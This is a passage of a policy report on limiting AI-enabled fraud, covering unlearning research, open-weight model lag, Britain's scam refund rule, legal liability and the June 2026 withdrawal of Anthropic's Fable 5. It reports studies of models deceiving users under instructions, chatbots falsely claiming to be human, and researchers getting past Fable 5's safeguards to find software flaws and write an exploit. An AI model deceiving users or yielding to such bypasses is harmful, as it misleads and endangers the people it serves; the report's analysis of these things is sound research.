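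On one model with 4 billion parameters, this method reduced the share of harmful requests that the model carried out from 22.5% to 3.9%, with no loss on the matching harmless ones. On another model of about the same size, the share fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. The method is promising, but it works only when the harmful request differs from the harmless one, as a request to exploit a flaw differs from a request to repair it. A fraudster's request for a payment letter can match a real supplier's word for word. The model's internal activity is then the same for both, so the method cannot separate them.

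Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove a behaviour instead of knowledge. They studied two models that knew the right answer to a question but gave a wrong one when their instructions told them to please the user or protect some other interest. The simplest effective method trained the models to answer as if those instructions weren't there. This nearly eliminated the deception, but the models also began to ignore legitimate instructions. When asked to keep 30 harmless secrets, such as a surprise for a friend, they kept 27 and 28 before the training and only two afterwards. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge showed no damage.

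A second method avoided most of this. Tang and Khanna trained the models to acknowledge the pressure in their reasoning but still answer honestly, and included examples of legitimate instructions to follow. Deception fell from 50.4% to 2.5% in one model and from 66.6% to 1.0% in the other, while both kept nearly as many secrets as before. Removing a harmful behaviour therefore does not always damage related useful behaviour.

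But the behaviour they removed is a model deceiving its own user about something that the model has information to show is false. A fraudster who asks for a phishing email is the user and isn't deceived, and the model may have no information showing that the email is false. The method would better suit the dating apps that Anthropic investigated, where the users were the victims and the model must have had information that its claim to be human was untrue. A provider could try to train its models to reject instructions to deceive users this way while still playing characters in games and stories. It would have to keep the models on its own servers, though, because a little further training brought most of the deception back.

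Helpful and harmful uses of persuasion look even harder to separate. The skills that help a model persuade people of the truth also help it mislead them, according to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Weakening those skills would make a doctor's chatbot worse at persuading patients to take their medicine. Anyone with an open-weight model could probably restore them, since Dalmiere and colleagues needed only modest training to make a small model more persuasive.

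### How quickly other models catch up

Even perfect removal protects people only while criminals can't get a comparable model that has the ability. Freely available models already write convincing scam emails, so removing that ability no longer protects people. For newer abilities, how long removal protects people depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best private ones.

In August 2025, EleutherAI estimated that lag at six to twelve months, based on studies from 2024. The AI Security Institute's 2026 estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking, so the two figures don't show that the lag has shrunk. Still, a government planning in late 2026 shouldn't count on much more than half a year before an ability of this kind becomes public.

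The lag shows when someone published a comparable model, but not how cheaply others could build one. The small Llama model in the British persuasion experiments gives a rough indication of the cost. With help from a reward model, it was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model that was far larger. The experiments ended in May 2025, so the smaller model reached that level within about nine months, although the reward model was itself built on GPT-4o.

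The way developers now improve models makes the models' abilities harder to contain. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. People who have downloaded a model can apply such techniques themselves, so a developer may test an open-weight model, find it safe and publish it, and someone else may make it considerably more capable a year later. Filtering the training data offers some protection because better reasoning doesn't supply facts the model never learned, although it may help the model work them out.

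Distillation, which trains a weaker model to imitate a strong model's answers to many questions, can speed up the spread of an ability. It is a normal part of AI development, and Beam's developer used it to combine one model trained for ability with another trained for safety. It also lets a company acquire some of a rival's progress without repeating the research, as Anthropic accuses Alibaba of doing. The small model that wrote emails in the German phishing trial gained a little of GPT-4o's skill in much the same way.

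A provider can make distillation harder by limiting how much each customer may ask and by closing suspicious accounts. It can also keep its best model private, because outsiders can't imitate answers they never see. For dangerous biology, filters on a closed-weight model also help by blocking the text someone would need to teach a filtered open-weight model. In this case, controlling use and limiting ability depend on each other. Filters can block much less for ordinary emails, because each request in a distillation campaign may look like normal office work, and only the volume and the pattern of accounts reveal the campaign.

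Distillation can also produce a new model that lacks an ability removed from the original. Rathi and Radford, like EleutherAI, point to an experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn something and then trained a new model to imitate it. The new model picked up the remaining abilities without the hidden traces that unlearning usually leaves. The models were small, with at most 500 million parameters, but the approach could spare a developer the need to find every dangerous document.

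None of this helps if another developer publishes an equally capable model without filtering its training data. Filtering costs little, so a company that already wants to publish its weights has no strong commercial reason to refuse. Getting every company to filter is harder, because the leading developers of open-weight models work under rival governments and a single unfiltered release would make the knowledge available.

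## Whether defences outside AI systems reduce fraud

Anyone can already download a model that writes convincing scam emails, so much of the protection against fraud has to come from banks, mail services, phone companies and online platforms. The results of their defences are easier to measure than those of a chatbot's refusals, because both the sending and receiving banks have a record of a stolen payment. It is harder to tell how much of the theft involved AI.

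### How much reported fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. About 2% of the complaints (22,364) mentioned AI, and these accounted for about 4% of the losses ($893 million). Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million. The fraud on the bookkeeper would count as business email compromise, a category in which only 135 of 24,768 complaints mentioned AI.

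These figures almost certainly undercount the frauds in which criminals used AI. A victim sees only the finished message, and a good email from a model looks much like one from a person. The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams of all kinds, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the same gap would exist if criminals had run all the other scams without AI. Better evidence comes from the scam insiders who told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT in their daily work. The FBI blames similar criminal businesses in Southeast Asia for most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion.

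The FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI, so the label doesn't show that AI caused the loss, either. It would cover a fake fund that claimed to use AI trading software, even if people had written every message. A scammer who did use a model might have taken the same money without it. The harm that AI adds could therefore be more or less than $893 million.

Larger estimates don't solve this. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that true losses were about seven times those reported to the FBI, with AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Multiplying the FBI's figure for AI-enabled fraud by seven gives the same amount, so the $6.3 billion is probably not separate evidence.

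### A British rule that makes banks repay victims

The best evidence on a downstream defence comes from Britain and concerns *authorised push payment* scams, in which a criminal tricks people into making a bank transfer themselves. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Banks already had to refund payments that a customer hadn't authorised, but only a voluntary code, which many large banks had signed, covered refunds for these scams.

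Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. They can hold back up to £100, and can refuse customers who were careless, unless a vulnerability made the scam harder for them to resist. The rule covers individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees, so it would protect the bookkeeper's firm only if it was that small.

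The rule works by changing who loses money when a scam succeeds. The table shows this for a £100 scam payment. The "before" column uses average refund rates for 2023, and the last column applies when the rule covers the payment in full.

| Who pays | Before | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sending bank that had signed the code | £68 | £50 |
| Sending bank that hadn't | £17 | £50 |
| Receiving bank | usually nothing | £50 |

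The biggest change is for the receiving bank. Criminals collect stolen money through *mule accounts*, whose holders pass the money on. A bank that was careless about opening accounts used to leave other banks and their customers with the losses, and now it pays half. On these figures, the cost of an outgoing scam fell for banks that had signed the code, so any new incentive was mostly on the receiving side. Interviews in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, are consistent with this. These banks said the rule had mainly sped up work they were already doing, and the effect was clearest in their controls on incoming payments.

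Other firms described bigger changes. At one that hadn't signed the code, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls because of the refunds the firm expected to pay. It began holding risky payments for checks, improved its warnings and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about 50% below forecast.

Another bank added an indicator to its app that shows customers whether the bank is really calling them. Together with new detection rules, the indicator contributed to a fall of more than 70% in reported scams by criminals posing as the bank. The firms reported these results themselves, but the indicator is promising against AI fraud in particular. It should work as well against a cloned voice as against a human impostor, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the caller sounds.

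### How far losses fell

The rule applied to all banks at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared the banks before and after the rule, using monthly data from firms that handle about 95% of the transfers in the system where most of these scams take place.

They dated each scam by when the money left the account. To treat early and late months alike, they counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which captured 80% of the value reported for the 2023 baseline. The baseline ran from April to December 2023, and the period under the rule from October 2024 to September 2025. They treated the nine months in between as a transition, because banks were already preparing. Since losses peak every summer, Frontier Economics used a regression that allows for the season:

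$$Y_t = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{Transition}_t + \beta_2\,\text{Rule}_t + \text{summer months} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the value of scams in month $t$, $\alpha$ is the baseline level, $\varepsilon_t$ is unexplained variation, and $\beta_2$ is the change under the rule. The estimated fall was £6.1 million a month, or 21%, which is £73 million a year. Other reasonable choices of transition period and season gave falls of £5.5 million to £7.7 million a month. Scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. At an average of 1.7 payments per scam, that is nearly 35,000 fewer scams a year.

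A before-and-after comparison can't show by itself that the rule caused the fall. The main evidence that it did is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scams cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't cut them at all. Part of this pattern would probably have appeared without any rule, since a firm that has an unusually bad year tends to do better later.

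Two other measures took effect at about the same time. From 30 October 2024, a new law let banks hold suspicious payments for longer. The Payment Systems Regulator also extended a service that checks whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the account. The evaluators therefore attribute the fall to the refund rule "at least partially". When the regulator announced the results, it credited the refund rule with the whole reduction. The exact split matters less for the choice between limiting models and defending elsewhere, because the other two measures are also defences outside AI systems.

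The result is harder to reconcile with a rise in claims reported by UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Claims in the most comparable category grew by 20% in 2025, from £384 million to £461 million. The evaluators point out that UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 claims concern money that people sent before the rule.

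This explains some of the rise but probably not all of it. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's claims were still 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. The evaluators' count of scam payments also climbed in 2025 and reached 44,600 in June, above its 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from small scams, such as sales of goods that never arrive, and some firms reported that fraudsters were splitting large payments into small ones to avoid triggering alarms. The first-year fall in losses looks real but may not last.

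### Fraud that moved elsewhere

The rule doesn't cover transfers to foreign accounts. Consumers' losses on those were fairly steady from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million that year to £60 million in 2025. Most people the evaluators interviewed thought fraudsters had shifted at least some of their activity to payments the rule doesn't cover, but there is no good way to measure how much.

This uncertainty is large enough to decide whether the rule was worth its cost.

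| Yearly effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured losses | £73m gain |
| Banks' extra spending on prevention, claims and reporting | £44m to £56m cost |
| **Net benefit, main estimate** | **£17m to £29m** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims haven't reported yet | £18m gain |
| Growth in scams sent abroad, if the rule caused all of it | £39m cost |
| **Net benefit with both added** | **-£4m to £8m** |

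The last line treats foreign transfers pessimistically, because some of that growth would surely have happened anyway. It also leaves out victims' distress, which refunds don't remove, and the inconvenience to honest customers when a bank delays their payments.

The rule also does not cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Scam losses on these payments grew from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. But the losses were already growing before the regulator settled the details of the rule, and they fell slightly once it took effect. The evaluators' main figures include many of these losses.

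All these estimates assume that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule. If AI was making scams more common or more convincing, the rule prevented more than £73 million in losses. Frontier Economics considers this likely but couldn't quantify it, and it didn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. The evaluation is evidence that a defence at the bank reduces fraud in general. The result should largely apply to AI-written scams, because a blocked transfer protects the victim whoever wrote the message, but nobody has tested this directly.

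### Name checks, frozen transfers and warnings

The British name check, Confirmation of Payee, now covers about 99% of transfers in the main payment system. It could warn the bookkeeper that the new account isn't in the timber supplier's name. It would do much less for the victim of a fake investment, who means to pay the account the fraudster gave her. The evaluation doesn't separately estimate how much fraud the check prevents. The spam estimate that Anderljung and Hazell cite is likewise a count of messages and doesn't measure how much money mail filters save.

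Banks can sometimes freeze money after a victim has sent it. In 2025, an FBI team asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases, mostly within the United States, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. In one case, an elderly buyer in Missouri had sent $1.3 million to a criminal posing as a title company, and the bank froze the account. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the payment, and the sending bank recalled it. The two frauds may have had nothing in common except the bank account, so a model's provider would have had little chance of connecting them.

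But the 58% doesn't apply to fraud as a whole. The cases averaged about $300,000 each and made up only 0.4% of complaints to the FBI. Freezing money also depends on acting quickly, and frozen money isn't always returned. In Britain, sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of claims that qualified for a refund. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, and cryptocurrency payments are generally much harder to reverse than bank transfers.

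Warning people during a scam can limit their losses. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of ongoing cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed. One was about to withdraw $750,000 from his retirement savings. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved victims $226 million that year, or about $60,000 each. The estimate depends on a guess about how much they would otherwise have sent, but even a quarter of that amount would justify a few thousand phone calls or visits.

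General education is cheaper and reaches people before a scam begins. The short lesson that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved the effect of AI political persuasion, but their participants had no money at stake. A fraud victim may have trusted the scammer for months. British banks report that such customers often ignore warnings, and that staff may need several calls, sometimes lasting hours, to convince them. A lesson at school or in a banking app might help someone recognise a first suspicious message, but it is unlikely to replace a call from the bank when a customer is about to pay.

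### Whether cheap AI fraud could outgrow these defences

A defence that cuts losses by a fixed share can lose its benefit quickly if criminals make more attempts. If it reduces losses by a share $d$, and losses otherwise grow in line with attempts, the growth that would cancel the benefit is

$$\frac{d}{1-d}$$

After the British fall of 21%, losses would have to rise by about 27% to return to their earlier level. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, for many reasons. With similar growth, a country's losses would return to their earlier level in about a year unless its banks kept improving their defences.

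Some of those defences are hard to expand. A bank needs trained staff to talk a customer out of a payment, while a chatbot could, at almost no cost, coach the customer to ignore them. One supplier of fraud software told the evaluators, "There are only so many payments you can stop." Small one-off payments are especially hard to stop because they look normal, and questioning all of them would overwhelm a bank's staff and annoy its customers. One firm called prevention in these cases "almost non-existent". AI could make small scams, the kind that grew in Britain in 2025, more profitable by cutting the labour each one takes.

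Other defences can handle a growing number of scams. Software already checks each payment, and a thousand more scam emails add no work for the bank until someone tries to pay. AI also helps fraudsters produce messages more than it helps them get accounts to collect the money. If banks get better at closing these mule accounts, a fraudster who can write to a million people may still have nowhere to receive their payments. Some criminals will turn to foreign accounts or cryptocurrency, so banks also need to monitor payment routes that the refund rule doesn't cover.

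American data give some reason to doubt that better AI writing has already overwhelmed these defences. Losses from business email compromise were only 3% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and complaints about phishing fell by more than a third. Over the same two years, losses from investment scams nearly doubled. Criminals may have used AI to put more effort into long deceptions, or the growth may have other causes, such as the spread of cryptocurrency. The figures, which cover only what victims reported, suggest that easily produced, well-written emails haven't been enough to cause a surge in every kind of fraud, but they provide little evidence about automated agents that can run a whole scam.

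### Who pays for the protection

British banks' total bill for refunds didn't change under the rule, because smaller losses offset more generous refunds. Their other costs rose by the £44 million to £56 million in the table. Most firms seem able to afford this, but it is harder on small and growing ones. At one firm, the increase in refunds alone equalled 2.6% of revenue. Smaller firms also have less money to spread across fighting different kinds of fraud, and some evidence suggests they moved resources away from frauds the rule doesn't cover.

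Banks refunded 65% of victims' losses under the rule, up from 54%, though rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record scams differently. Some victims don't claim because they don't know they can. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, and about half of recent victims had tried to get their money back. The evaluators found no evidence that refunds made customers careless, as some firms had feared.

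The companies scammers use to find victims don't share the cost. In Britain, 69% of these scams start on online platforms, and calls and texts account for 31% of the money lost. The regulator plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use, and wants technology and telephone companies to do much more. For now, a platform that removes a scam advertisement saves the banks money but may lose advertising revenue.

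## Who should carry the legal duty to prevent misuse

Britain's refund rule made banks pay for scams that succeed, which gave them a reason to stop scams. A law could put a similar duty on someone more directly involved with the AI model: the person who misuses it, the deployer, the model provider for each model it releases, or a large AI company for everything it does.

Lawyers often begin with the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American lawmakers, recommends this as a starting point but acknowledges that people will disagree about who that party is. In the bookkeeper's case, the fraudster could prevent the loss at no cost by not sending the email, but the law has more trouble enforcing that than any of the other measures. The provider could investigate the fraudster's account, the deployer could stop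 its product from looking up private individuals, and the bank could compare two names.

### The person who misuses AI

LawAI suggests that the law may have reason to concentrate on the user when misuse is deliberate, because only the user knows for certain what he intends. The law mostly does so already. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that identity fraud is illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI. A new offence of fraud by AI would therefore add little except a longer sentence. The likelihood of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment, so more money for investigators would probably deter more fraud than a new offence would.

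Even good investigators can't easily arrest someone in a guarded compound in Cambodia. The person carrying out the scam may also be a trafficked worker who can't simply stop. Victims bear the loss until a court makes someone pay, and suing is little help to someone who lost £60, because a lawyer costs far more.

New offences are more useful where older laws left a gap. Nearly every American state now bans sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove such images when someone reports them. Political deepfakes have been harder to regulate. More than half the states have banned deceptive AI-made campaign material or required disclaimers on it, but federal courts blocked the laws in Hawaii and California because they were broad enough to discourage parody and satire. Legislators ran into the same difficulty as filter designers,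 since whether a fake video of a candidate is a lie or a joke depends on how people present it and who is watching.

Fraud law avoids most of this difficulty because taking money by deceit has a settled meaning. Because manipulation has no settled meaning, a law against it is likely to be either narrow or open to challenge.

### The deployer

A deployer knows what its product is for, so it can set more precise rules than would be practical for the underlying model. A bank's chatbot has no reason to write letters from timber suppliers, so the bank can block them without inconveniencing anyone. LawAI gives the example of a platform that bans customers from using its AI tools to make political advertisements but still allows political speech.

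But many deployers are small firms that would struggle to monitor their customers, and some, like the studio behind the dating apps, are themselves the fraudsters. A legal duty to protect its users would have given the authorities another charge to bring against the studio, but they would still have had to find it and take action against it in China.

Rules for deployers can also apply much more widely than legislators intend. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, though it concerned discrimination rather than misuse. The bill required impact assessments and risk plans for AI systems that made decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters, and it defined a decision as anything with a material effect on someone's access to them. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an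 assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. An employer who asked a chatbot to help write the job description might have needed one too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such duties to discourage companies from adopting AI, or to leave each decision about it to senior managers, even though new technologies usually spread best when ordinary staff experiment with them. This is a good argument against broad duties to assess every use, but a much weaker one against a narrow rule, such as one that forbids shops from instructing a chatbot to secretly favour sponsored products.

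### How a rule for deployers can make a product less safe

Rules for deployers alone may backfire, according to Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, he compares them to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers might then check less, because they would know that the restaurants had to check anyway.

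The argument comes from an economic model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A model maker first adds an amount of safety $x$ to a product, then a deployer adds a further amount $y$. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. In the simplest version, with revenue split equally, the profits are

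$$\text{model maker: } \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y)-x^2 \qquad\qquad \text{deployer: } \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y)-y^2$$

Without any rule, each firm adds safety until the cost of adding more would exceed its half of the extra revenue. Both firms stop at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50.

Now suppose a regulator requires deployers to sell only products with a safety of at least 0.49. The product is already slightly safer than that, but the rule lowers its safety to 0.49. The model maker moves first and knows that the deployer must meet the minimum. If the model maker adds no safety, the deployer will supply all of it, because it still makes a tiny profit by doing so and would make none by leaving the market. The model maker therefore adds nothing, which reduces its revenue by about 0.005 but saves it 0.0625 in costs.

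| Rule | Model maker adds | Deployer adds | Product's safety | Model maker's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Model maker must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall in safety in the second row is small, but a weaker rule can lower it further. With these formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the model maker to add nothing and the deployer to do only what the rule requires, so safety falls by as much as a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule lowers safety however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. In their worked example, letting the firms renegotiate the split once they know the rule changes how much each earns,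 but safety again falls to 0.49.

A strict rule that applies only to deployers doesn't backfire in this way, but it leaves the deployer with no profit, because the model maker contributes just enough to keep it in business. In reality, some deployers would close.

In the last row, the product is twice as safe as without any rule, and both firms earn more. They couldn't reach this result through an informal agreement. Once the model maker had added its 0.50, the deployer could raise its own profit from 0.250 to 0.313 by adding only 0.25, and the model maker would end up worse off than if it had never agreed. A rule that binds both firms removes that incentive.

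The calculation assumes that customers pay for safety, but the victim of a scam email usually isn't a customer of the company whose model wrote it. If nobody pays extra for a writing assistant that blocks fraudsters, firms will provide little protection voluntarily, and even a modest legal minimum will require more. Laufer and colleagues show that a rule can't backfire in that case. So for fraud, their result is a weaker objection to rules for deployers than it first appears.

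Another assumption, that a unit of safety from the deployer is as good as one from the model maker, works in the opposite direction. A deployer can't replace a provider's account investigations, because a fraudster may spread his work over five products and each deployer sees only its own part. If providers cut back on investigations because the law had made deployers responsible, the loss could be larger than the table shows. Laufer says that the calculation doesn't measure any existing law. It is best used as a reason to ask what the other firms will stop doing if a proposed duty is adopted.

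The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both kinds of company. Its ban on harmful manipulation has applied to both suppliers and users of AI systems since February 2025. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to give information about their models to firms that build on them, and makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which includes harmful manipulation among these large-scale risks. The Act's timetable let the European Commission enforce the duties on model makers from August 2026, so there is little experience yet of how the two sets of duties work together.

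### The model provider

A few providers supply models to thousands of deployers, so regulators would have fewer companies to watch if the duty fell on providers. A provider can also fix a weakness in a model once, and the fix reaches every product that uses it. LawAI thinks rules for models work best for harms that anyone can recognise without knowing the context. For sexual images of children, it suggests that every company involved in producing them could be liable for the whole harm, so that none could leave prevention to the others.

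Most misuse is hard for a provider to recognise. A provider that is liable for scam emails but can't identify them has a reason to refuse anything that looks risky, including requests from honest users. Large companies can pay for the lawyers and tests that a strict duty requires, but a start-up may give up. If small companies are exempted for this reason, fraudsters can switch to them. LawAI warns that when it is easy to enter a market, rules that bind only the established firms may move business to less scrupulous ones.

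Legislators also have to decide which models the law covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Critics complained that it would cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing got cheaper, so legislators added a minimum training cost of $100 million. At about the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Its performance came partly from using more computing power on each answer, which a threshold based on training doesn't measure.

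A law could instead cover any model that has a particular dangerous ability. Developers would then have a reason not to test for that ability, even though the public relies heavily on their tests to learn what new models can do.

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, opposes a different plan, in which licensed private bodies would check whole AI systems against safety goals set by the government. He objects that the inspected companies would pay their inspectors, as banks once paid the agencies that rated their investments. He also fears that this kind of oversight would slow the spread of defensive tools. He prefers clear rules against specific misuse, perhaps with identity checks for the most sensitive abilities. This approach is sensible for hacking or biology, but it leaves only the rules against misuse to deal with fraud, which can rely on ordinary abilities such as writing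 a polite email.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

The United States has no general law that lets the government keep a dangerous model off the market, but in June 2026 the government used export rules to do so.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its new model, and the less restricted Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

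The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it find several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested other models on the same tasks, less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the reported technique added almost no risk, and the order took a product away from a very large number of people to prevent something they could do with other tools.

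The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers who were doing ordinary work and had no part in the dispute, which is the kind of harm that opponents of duties on models predict. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster warnings about misuse. According to DW, the Commerce Secretary wrote that the government lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for and address security risks.

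It isn't clear that the order was legal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company *releases* the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, but the rules don't count handing over a runnable program as a release of its source code, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the code from it. At least one company sued on June 23.

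Critics also objected to how the government had acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

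An executive order in June called for a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. Just Security notes that the order creates no compulsory licence and that the president would need authority from Congress to impose one. But Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that by late June OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

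The episode gives some support to both sides. A government can cut off nearly all of a model's users within hours if one company hosts it, which no rule about uses could achieve. But it couldn't do the same to an open-weight model, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 a few weeks later. The order also failed as a targeted measure because it required the provider to distinguish between users by a fact it didn't know. Everyone lost access as a result, including people who used the models to defend their own software.

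### The company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of to models or uses. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced AI. Such a company would have duties covering its security, staff and internal use of AI as well as its models.

They compare this with the way American law treats banks. Regulators can approve each drug because what its maker does later doesn't usually make medicine that has left the factory more dangerous. But a careless bank can make its products risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. AI providers are more like banks. If a provider dismissed the staff who investigate suspicious accounts, fraudsters would find its models more useful the next day, though the models hadn't changed.

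Some risks also come from combining models. Suppose a company has one model that can carry out long tasks alone but lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker one that has that knowledge. Each might pass a safety test, but the two could be dangerous together. A duty on the company would cover the combination.

Placing the duty on the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model, which matter when companies change their products every few weeks. The law could require a company to report on any dangerous abilities it had found, both at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to add new ones. Stricter versions could require a chief risk officer, outside auditors, or inspections like those at nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose among these options.

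A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and it would be easy to spot among the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer, though they favour heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure.

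A duty on the largest companies wouldn't reach small developers whose models can already write good scam emails, or criminals who have downloaded those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan intend their proposal for new and extreme risks and would leave fraud largely to existing law. But a company-wide duty could still help reduce fraud, because account investigations are among the better controls on it, and they depend on a company's staff, records and contacts with other firms rather than on its models. A law could require large providers to keep a team of investigators and to respond to warnings from banks and messaging services.

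California and New York passed laws in 2025 that place some of the duty on large developers of the most advanced models. These developers must publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million.

That is a strong rule only if the frameworks contain firm promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Many companies write only that they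 "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, so it is hard to prove that they broke a promise. A law that fines companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to keep those rules vague.

### What companies promise about manipulation

Companies' policies on persuasion differ in much the same way as the proposed laws. OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion among the abilities the company would track in new models, alongside hacking and help with weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and now deals with it through rules on use, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and through investigations of accounts that run influence operations.

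Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 as a *critical capability level*, a point at which a model could do severe harm unless the company took further precautions. This level covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations. The company's experiments on investments, policy and health are part of its effort to measure that ability.

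In principle, Google DeepMind's approach gives more protection against a sudden advance, because the company has to test for the ability before it can know whether the threshold applies. OpenAI's investigators may learn about the advance only once someone is exploiting it. But a threshold for severe harm does little about gradual gains. OpenAI was still tracking persuasion when it released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was considerably more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Ordinary scams would also fall well below Google DeepMind's threshold, so both companies rely on controlling use to prevent them.

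Either company can also change its policy when it likes, as OpenAI did. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Some frameworks also let companies judge a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so when one company relaxes its standards, others can use that to justify relaxing theirs.

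## What studies would show which approach works

Legislators and companies are choosing between limits on models and controls on use without a direct comparison of the two. A comparison would test both on the same harm, such as invoice fraud against small firms. It would measure how much fraud each approach prevented, how much it only moved elsewhere, and how much honest use it also prevented. Nobody seems to have published such a study, although several experiments contain parts of it.

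### The closest experiments so far

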